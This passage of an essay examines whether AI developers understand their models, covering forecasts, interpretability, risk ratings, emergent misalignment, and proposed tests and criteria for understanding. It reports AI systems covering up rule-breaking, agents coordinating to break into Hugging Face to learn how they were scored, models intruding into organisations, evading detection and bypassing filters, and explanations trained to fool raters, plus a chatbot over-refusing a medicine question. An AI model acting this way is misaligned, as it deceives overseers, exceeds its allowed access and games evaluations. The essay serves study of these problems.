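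The engineers made the successful forecasts without any explanation of how GPT-4 works internally. They understood one part of training, how loss depends on computing power, but they could not use this to predict how GPT-4 would answer a particular question.

Trends in capability have been less regular. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports on the model's abilities and risks at release. It combines many benchmark results into one score per model and draws a straight line through the company's leading models before Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable class. Extending that line would have predicted the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 correctly but underestimated Opus 5 and the Mythos models. Anthropic published the line along with these results, so it was not a forecast made in advance.

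Benchmark scores can also fail to predict how a model will do on a long project. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three attempts are too few to measure the difference, but anyone relying on the test scores would have expected similar results from both models.

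### What developers say they do not understand

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that when a model summarises a financial document, developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. He concluded that developers cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. He added that models had already behaved in unexpected ways, though none of this had yet become a major concern.

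Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3 per cent of them at most. His essay argued for more interpretability research, which gave him a reason to stress how little developers knew, but a company that sells models has at least as strong a reason to play this down.

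He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced models, within five to ten years. He gave Anthropic's goal for 2027 as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". It is too early to judge the prediction or the goal. Even in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether a method detects most of a model's problems, because nobody has a complete list of them.

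By 2026 Anthropic was using a probe to check Opus 5's internal activations for signs of harmful hacking during every conversation. Suspicious conversations go to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. The probe can be useful even if nobody knows how Opus 5 would have carried out the request.

Anthropic has also analysed a model's internal features to interpret its misbehaviour. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, early versions of the model sometimes broke rules and covered it up. When they did, features that researchers associate with concealment and strategic manipulation were active. If these labels are accurate, this is evidence that the cover-ups were not accidental. But the researchers were explaining behaviour they had already seen, rather than predicting it.

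### How the risk ratings changed

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In February 2026 it rated this risk as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Opus 5 system card of 24 July, it rated the risk as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Three weeks later it raised the rating from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating was unchanged in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September.

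The rating got worse while the test results improved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the best results up to then on the company's automated audit of behaviour, and that Opus 5.5 did better still. But the rating also depends on how far Anthropic trusts its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the worse rating to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

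A rating can change without either version being an error, just as a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent in the morning and 40 per cent at noon may have judged the evidence correctly both times. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These evaluations dated back to April, so the evidence already existed when Anthropic published its July rating. Whether that rating was reasonable depends on how easily Anthropic could have found the intrusions before then.

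The July rating also relied heavily on earlier ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 posed no greater risk than Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, because Opus 5 was no more capable overall and its tendencies were no more worrying. The rating for Fable 5 built on the assessment of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had underestimated the risk from Mythos Preview, it would probably have repeated the mistake with the other two.

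Nobody can score these ratings the way OpenAI scored its forecast of GPT-4's loss. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a year and "low" means 1 per cent. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 99.9 per cent under "very low" and 99 per cent under "low", so it favours "very low" by a factor of about 1.009. It would take roughly 250 such years to favour "very low" by a factor of ten.

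Some of the claims behind the ratings are easier to check. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without people noticing. Amodei had warned that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, and compared testing a model for deceit to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. Such tests are more informative if the models are bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. In two tests of this ability, Opus 5 escaped detection more often than some recent models, though less often than Mythos Preview.

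Anthropic also reported that Opus 5, when used by staff, tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. Later monitoring can show whether the rate stays that low. But a rate just under 0.01 per cent would mean almost a thousand attempts in ten million outputs.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported a surprising result that revealed a gap in understanding. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no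 such answers.

In another experiment, the researchers used the same kind of insecure code but had users request it for a computer security class. The resulting model did not become generally hostile, so the code alone could not explain the effect. It seemed to matter whether the assistant was helping or deceiving the user.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, so they had no forecast of their own to check. To guard against hindsight, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results before publishing, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, but much better than asking people, once the result was well known, what they would have expected. Betley and colleagues wrote that a mature science of alignment would be able to predict such effects.

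Later research partly explained this result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after this kind of training. They found a feature that was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. This suggests that training on insecure code had made the model act more like a bad character in general.

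The intervention is good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, but the researchers were again explaining a known result. They could test their explanation by predicting, before any training, which other narrow sets of examples would make a model misbehave generally.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of many AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

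OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents, so it evidently did not expect them to work together or reach an outside company. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation scored the agents, rather than at stealing the answers. Training rewards models for high scores, which explains in hindsight why the agents would try to learn how the scoring works, but it would have explained stealing the answers at least as well. Someone who had predicted only that the agents would cheat would have been roughly right without knowing what they would go after. METR was right to say "seemed", because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

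The incident combined a failure of ordinary security with a failure to predict what the agents would do. An engineer with a complete account of the agents' mechanisms could still have missed the weakness in their isolation. If she had found it, she would also have had to predict that hundreds of agents would exploit it together. The same applies to Anthropic's intrusions, in which the models exploited an opportunity that misconfigured evaluations had created.

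### Configuration mistakes and ignored warnings

Some failures are unrelated to how a model works. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from a Russian technology site, describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed.

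A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught, so the absence of alarms was not evidence that the filters were working. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

This mistake affects how much people should trust Anthropic's ratings, though it shows almost nothing about whether Anthropic understood its models. Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the filters were off, and did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. According to the Russian report, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other problems it doesn't know about.

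Sometimes somebody notices a problem, but the company goes ahead anyway. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the formal tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it. The testers apparently had only a vague feeling, but it was a better guide than the tests.

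### Withheld models and missing predictions

Developers also catch problems in internal tests before release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI authorised it to do. OpenAI's testing worked, but finding a behaviour in a test is easier than predicting it. And because the public never used the model, nobody can compare OpenAI's concerns with what would have happened.

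Not every unreleased model is a success of this kind. In its August report, Anthropic described Model 2, a strong unreleased model that its staff use heavily. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

We can't infer from the published cases how often developers are right, because surprises are more likely to become public than routine successes. Suppose a company's engineers make 1,000 predictions about a model, and 950 come true. If the public hears about 40 of the 50 failures and 10 of the successes, the engineers would appear to be wrong 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

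A developer's choice of which incidents to report can also hide failures. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the August risk report. According to the Russian report, the model's review noted that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

Outside reviewers may also have to rely on the company's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

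Researchers would need the predictions that companies recorded before each release, including the unremarkable ones that came true, to find out how often developers are right. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register performance predictions before training large models and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

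## Whether criteria for understanding powerful AI can be fixed

Even if companies recorded their predictions before each release, somebody would have to decide which predictions matter and how many must come true before a developer can claim to understand a model. That decision requires a criterion, meaning a standard precise enough for two people to check whether someone meets it. A criterion is easy to write, but people can often meet it without understanding the model, and one that suits this year's models may not suit next year's.

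### Five tests and how to cheat on them

Suppose an engineer claims to understand why a chatbot refuses some questions about medicines and answers others. The table describes five ways to test her claim. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Test | Procedure | Pass mark | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | She predicts whether the chatbot will refuse each of 200 questions that she has not seen | 90% right | Put the questions to a copy of the chatbot |
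| Predicting the effect of internal changes | She predicts how refusals will change when a colleague disables each of 50 components | 80% right | Always predict "no change", if most components don't matter |
| Repairing a fault | She stops the chatbot refusing harmless questions | Harmless refusals fall from 30% to 3%, and no other behaviour changes by more than 1 point | Retrain the chatbot on examples of good answers |
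| Rebuilding the mechanism | She writes a short program to replace the components that she thinks cause refusals | The chatbot makes the same decision on 95% of questions | Write a program that gets the same results by a different method |
| Teaching | She teaches a newcomer, who then predicts the chatbot's behaviour | The newcomer scores within 5 points of her | Teach the newcomer a list of suspicious words |

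A pass mark means little without a comparison to the score a person could get by guessing. If the chatbot refuses only 5 per cent of the questions, an engineer who predicts that it will answer every time will be right 95 per cent of the time. If examiners choose equal numbers of questions that the chatbot refuses and answers, the same strategy will score 50 per cent. They also have to keep the engineer away from copies of the chatbot, because she could use one to look up both its answers and the effects of internal changes.

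Combining the tests helps because a trick that works on one often fails on another. An engineer who retrained the chatbot to stop refusing harmless questions will be no better at predicting what it refuses. A newcomer who has learned that "overdose" leads to a refusal will do well on ordinary questions but will be wrong when the chatbot answers a question containing the word, so examiners should include such questions.

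People who understand a system can also fail some of these tests. An engineer's repair may fail because other components take over, or she may be bad at teaching. So a failed repair or a confused newcomer is weaker evidence against her understanding than a long run of wrong predictions.

### Five dimensions of a good explanation

These tests evaluate the person, whereas Barez and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating the explanation. They complain that researchers use incompatible measures, show examples where their own method works well, and often leave out failures and simple baselines. Barez and colleagues want every mechanistic explanation to do well on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Suppose researchers have found a circuit they think makes the chatbot refuse questions about dangerous doses (the figures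 below are invented).

Attribution faithfulness is the match between the importance that a method assigns to a component and the component's real effect. Researchers replace the component's activity with neutral values, measure how much the behaviour changes, and check over many prompts whether the changes correlate with the importance scores. If the scores are supposed to estimate the size of the effect, researchers also calculate the average error. For another measure, researchers patch the component's activity from a prompt that the chatbot refuses into a run on one that it answers, and calculate

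(*M*patched − *M*answered) / (*M*refused − *M*answered)

where *M* measures how strongly the chatbot tends to refuse. A result near 1 means that the copied activity brought most of the refusal with it. The measure can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and is unreliable when the two original runs barely differ.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. Researchers can count the share of prompts on which the circuit has a meaningful effect, or measure how much variation in the activations a reconstruction leaves unexplained. They can also replace the activations with the reconstruction and calculate the loss recovered:

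(*L*reconstructed − *L*ablated) / (*L*original − *L*ablated)

Here *L*ablated is the loss when researchers remove the activations. If the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss 6.0 and the reconstructed loss 2.4, the score is 0.9. This high score can be misleading, because removing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. If the lowest loss any model could reach is 1.6, the reconstruction has doubled the avoidable loss from 0.4 to 0.8. Under the scaling law described earlier, with α at 0.3, a model with a tenth as many weights as the original would have the same loss as the reconstruction.

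Findings are stable if they hold under changes that should not matter. Researchers test this by repeating the analysis with different random seeds, settings and prompt wordings. One measure of consistency across wordings is 1 − Var(*s*)/average(*s*²), where *s* is the effect of disabling the circuit. Equal effects score 1, and effects of 0.9 for one wording and 0.1 for another score about 0.61.

Causal validity has three parts:

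- **Necessity:** how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers disable the circuit. If the refusal rate falls from 90 to 18 per cent, necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8.
- **Sufficiency:** how much of the behaviour remains when researchers disable everything else. If the chatbot still refuses 63 per cent of the questions, sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7.
- **Specificity:** the effect on this behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If disabling the circuit changes refusals by 72 points and three other behaviours by 18 points in total, specificity is 72/90 = 0.8.

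Researchers should compare a circuit's necessity and sufficiency with those of random sets of components of the same size. They should also swap the circuit's activity between prompts and check whether the output changes to match.

Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people. Researchers compare how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour, find the cause of an error, and fix the error, both with and without the explanation. They also check whether different people interpret the explanation the same way.

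Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the model and behaviour, choose baselines such as single neurons or random directions, vary the seeds and settings, and then report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable results. Only one dimension, human interpretability, measures whether people understand anything, and it is the one they expect to be slow, expensive and subjective to measure. A circuit could score well on the other four even if nobody could use it to predict anything.

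The framework therefore gives researchers a common list of things to measure but does not establish how much is enough. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this, accepting that other formulas may be better in some contexts, that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another.

### When a clean result gives false confidence

Barez and colleagues think that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In their hypothetical example, a team searches 30 per cent of a model's computations for a deception circuit and finds none. Suppose the team had initially put the chance of such a circuit at 20 per cent, thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and was certain to recognise it. Finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 15 per cent (0.14/0.94). In practice the team would not know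 what share it had examined, or whether it would recognise the circuit.

A team may also study only the 1,000 features whose descriptions sound most relevant to bad behaviour, and so miss features that contribute to deception but have harmless-sounding descriptions. A sparse autoencoder may reproduce the model's activations by a different computation from the model's own, so finding no deception circuit in the autoencoder does not show that the model has none.

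Even thorough explanations get replaced. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family that includes adding hours on a clock. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and proposed a broader one that covers both. These explanations needed revision even though the networks were tiny and the mathematics was well known, so researchers who study a large model should expect more revisions.

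Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state how much they examined and with which tools. For example, a researcher should write that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of importance scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. A second team can then check the claim more easily by examining the same components.

### What the law and NIST ask for

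Lawmakers have described what people should be able to understand about an AI system, but have largely left open how to test that understanding. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, as shown by the European Commission on 27 July 2026, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks and, where applicable, information that helps people interpret the output.

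Article 86 applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person affected by the decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then tell her what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

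The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that lawmakers have postponed Article 13. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those also start in December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right it grants before then. Neither article would likely help the father whose chatbot refused to discuss paracetamol.

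The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed four principles, which are not law, in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The first three are that a system should give reasons for its outputs or processes, that its intended audience should understand those reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth is that a system should operate only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. A program that classifies birds, for example, should not name a species when shown an apple.

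Phillips and colleagues treat truth more carefully than the AI Act does. They point out that a system can give reasons that its audience understands but that are false, so they make accuracy a separate requirement. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. For example, a lender's system may judge 95 per cent of applications correctly but give the wrong reasons for most of its decisions. The accuracy figures that Article 13 of the Act requires measure the system's performance. Article 86 does not mention correctness, although a court might decide that a false explanation cannot be meaningful.

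None of these texts contains a pass mark for understanding, but consumer groups have suggested a purpose that could help set one. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A regulator could test this by giving a bank's explanations to people whose applications it had rejected, some of them wrongly, and seeing who decides to challenge. If the people wrongly rejected challenge no more often than the others, the explanations have failed, even if everyone finds them clear.

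### Why a criterion may not hold still

Models change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 sixty days after Opus 5, so a team that spent three months testing its understanding of Opus 5 would have finished after Opus 5.5 came out. Barez and colleagues advise regulators to re-evaluate automated analyses whenever developers train a model further. Re-evaluation is expensive, but it updates the results without changing the criterion, since the team can test its understanding of the new model in the same way.

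Changes in model design are a harder problem for fixed criteria. Many measures score a model by the next word it predicts, but diffusion language models produce several words at once and refine them in repeated steps. Other designs do not use standard attention, so a criterion requiring engineers to find the attention heads behind a behaviour could not apply to them. A criterion based on what people can predict or repair would still apply.

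People's judgments also change. Phillips and colleagues note that what someone finds meaningful shifts as she gains experience with a system. Physicists came to reason easily with forces that Leibniz had found unintelligible, and interpretability researchers now talk comfortably about features they would not have recognised ten years ago. If the criterion is that users find an explanation meaningful, the same explanation can therefore fail one year and pass the next. More people may also reach a required score on a prediction test as they learn, but the test itself stays the same.

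Explanations that change to suit the judges are more worrying. Suppose that half of an AI system's explanations are accurate, and that human raters approve 80 per cent of the accurate ones and 40 per cent of the inaccurate ones. Two thirds of the approved explanations are then accurate. Developers now train the system to win approval, and it learns to make its inaccurate explanations so persuasive that raters approve 80 per cent of those too. The overall approval rate has risen from 60 to 80 per cent, but an approved explanation is now no more likely to be accurate than a rejected one. Developers who looked only at the approval rate would think that the explanations had improved.

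This example exaggerates a real pressure. Barez and colleagues report that language models may adjust their explanations to what they infer a user would like, and may selectively present positive results. Barez and colleagues also expect that if researchers publish or deploy their methods for analyzing models, capable models could adapt by learning to store information in ways that resist analysis.

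### When AI systems write and grade the explanations

When one language model describes a model's features and a second checks the descriptions, the check catches far fewer errors if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model describes a million features and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. If the second model errs independently and misses 10 per cent of those errors, 10,000 wrong descriptions pass the check. If it shares most of the first model's misconceptions and misses 80 per cent of the errors, 80,000 pass.

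Barez and colleagues also warn of feedback loops. Developers may use automated interpretability to improve a model and then use the improved model to do more interpretability. Scores could rise with each round without anyone's understanding improving.

They propose several safeguards. Experts who review a sample of the descriptions should not know which ones an automated check has flagged or other methods have confirmed, so that they cannot just agree with the earlier verdict. Auditors should construct features with misleading patterns of activity and check whether the automated system describes them wrongly. They should also test the system on features that people have already explained, and publish an estimated error rate with every set of findings. Regulators should treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until people or causal tests have checked it.

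These measures can show that the automated system is reliable, but the person who signs off its results may still be unable to predict the model's behavior, repair the model or explain it on their own. A company therefore has to test its staff before it can claim that they understand a model.

### Whether some mechanisms are beyond people

People might also fail every reasonable test because the mechanism is too complex for a human mind to understand. The physicist Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, expects this to become normal. His main example is the search for top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from the shower of other particles each one decays into. Physicists traditionally looked for features they understood, such as signs that the shower contained a W boson, but neural networks trained on simulated data do significantly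 better.

Researchers have tried to extract a few simple quantities from such networks that would explain their success. According to Schwartz, the network always outperforms these quantities alone, and this extra performance is what makes it valuable. He expects the gap to grow. He also suggests that physicists value symmetries partly because they simplify physics for people, and that machines may use more powerful concepts that no human will ever understand.

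Schwartz is responding to Mario Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine that understands something should be able to transfer its knowledge to a person. He replies that nobody expects a person to teach calculus to a cat. The reply has some force, but people, unlike cats, can use notation, computers and the help of a thousand colleagues. His example also shows a gap that physicists have not closed, but it does not show that they can't close it.

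People have learned some concepts from machines. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four leading grandmasters using example positions. The grandmasters got better at finding the program's moves in positions that involved these concepts. The sample was small, and the players were among the best in the world at a game people have studied for centuries. But the result still counts against the idea that a superhuman system's concepts must all be beyond human understanding.

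In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give four reasons to think that intelligence can be understood in principle. First, scientists who declared something unknowable have usually been wrong, as the vitalists were when they thought chemistry could never account for life. Second, intelligence shows regularities, since much the same genes produce brains that can make hand axes and nuclear reactors. Third, a mother predicts her child better than any formal model of the brain does, which shows that human psychology has structure no theory yet captures. Fourth, researchers have already made progress, for example on what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

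The record of failed claims that something could never be known is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out the questions that nobody has answered yet. Biologists refuted vitalism without anyone being able to hold all the chemistry of a single cell in their head. The argument from regularity is better. If a network succeeds consistently at many tasks, something systematic must produce that success, but a description of it might be too long for a person to use.

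Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this about today's models. They doubt that a large language model must have a short, complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour may be spread across a thousand places. In the shorter *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they say that researchers have worked out how a small network does addition, but that nobody knows exactly why language models choose the chess moves they do. They claim that people could develop a general science of intelligence, much as they understand fire without being able to predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember. Schwartz is mostly discussing details of this kind, so his view and theirs could both be right.

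Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Deep Blue, a superhuman chess computer that people fully understood because programmers had written its code by hand. It is a good test case for the five criteria. Deep Blue's programmers could have repaired it, rebuilt it and taught others how it worked. But they could not have predicted all its moves without running it, because they would have had to play as well as it did. An examiner who relied only on predictions would have concluded that nobody understood Deep Blue.

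A test of whether people can predict a powerful AI's behavior should require predictions at the right level of detail. Deep Blue's programmers could reliably predict that it would not make an illegal move, and a safety team may only need to know that a model will not do certain things. If nobody can reliably predict even that, the test is still useful because it reveals this gap, and the criterion can stay the same for decades without anyone meeting it.

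### What can stay fixed

A criterion is most likely to last if it fixes the test and the number of errors allowed, but leaves people free to explain the model however they like. An engineer who thinks in diagrams and one who thinks in equations can take the same test, just as Huygens and Newton could agree about what an inverse-square force implied while disagreeing about whether it explained anything. Zhou and Danks similarly define intelligibility in a way that does not depend on whether a person believes she understands the system.

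A purpose also helps to set the pass mark. A team that wants the chatbot to annoy fewer parents can accept being wrong about one refusal in ten, but a team that has to decide whether the chatbot will help poisoners needs a lower error rate. The figure will still be somewhat arbitrary, but people can argue about the consequences of errors more easily than about what understanding really is. However, purposes change. Somebody may connect a chatbot that passed as a source of medical information to a pharmacy's ordering system, and the old pass mark will then be far too low.

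Experiments on overconfidence and hindsight show why engineers should register their predictions before the test. Examiners need to write new questions each time, because developers could otherwise train the model, or the engineers, on the old ones. The criterion stays fixed even though the questions change, just as a driving test can apply the same standard on different roads.

Examiners can also plant faults without telling the engineers where they are. Suppose they plant 20 faults, and the engineers find 18 of them and 9 natural faults that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the engineers have found about 90 per cent of the natural faults too, so there were about 10 and about one is still missing. That assumption matters a great deal, because examiners can plant only faults they have thought of. Some of the models should have no planted fault, since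 a team that reports a problem everywhere would otherwise get full marks.

### A criterion for one safety claim

Suppose a company wants to release its chatbot to the public and claims that the chatbot refuses at least 999 in 1,000 English requests for help with poisoning someone, and that its safety team understands why. A group outside the company could test the claim like this:

1. The group writes 3,000 such requests, and the chatbot must refuse every one. If it really complied with 1 in 1,000, it would get through all 3,000 without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time.
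2. The team registers its explanation. It then predicts the chatbot's response to 400 borderline questions, half of which the chatbot refuses. It must get 90 per cent right, and do at least 15 points better than colleagues who have not seen the explanation.
3. The team predicts the effects of 50 internal changes. Half are to components that it says cause refusals, and half to random components of the same size. It must get 45 right.
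4. The group trains 20 copies of the chatbot to comply when a request contains a secret trigger, and retrains another 20 harmlessly. The team must pick out all 20 faulty copies and wrongly accuse no more than one of the others. A team that finds 20 out of 20 can be 95 per cent confident that it would find at least 86 per cent of such faults.
5. A second team, which has only the written explanation, must get 85 per cent of the borderline questions right.

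A team that passed would have shown much more than most developers have about any behaviour of their models. It could not have passed by retraining the chatbot or memorising old answers, and someone else would have been able to use its explanation.

The criterion still leaves a lot untested. It covers only single requests in English, so the chatbot might comply in the twentieth message of a conversation, or in Welsh. The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to requests like those the group wrote, but a determined poisoner will keep rewording his until one works. The chatbot might also have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. The planted faults all depend on a trigger, while a natural fault may appear gradually. The company will have to run the tests again if it trains the chatbot further.

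The tests also don't measure whether the refusals are good ones. Barez and colleagues say more generally that understanding how a model refuses does not settle what it ought to value. The team would get a mark for correctly predicting that the chatbot will turn away the father who asked about paracetamol, even if it should have answered him.
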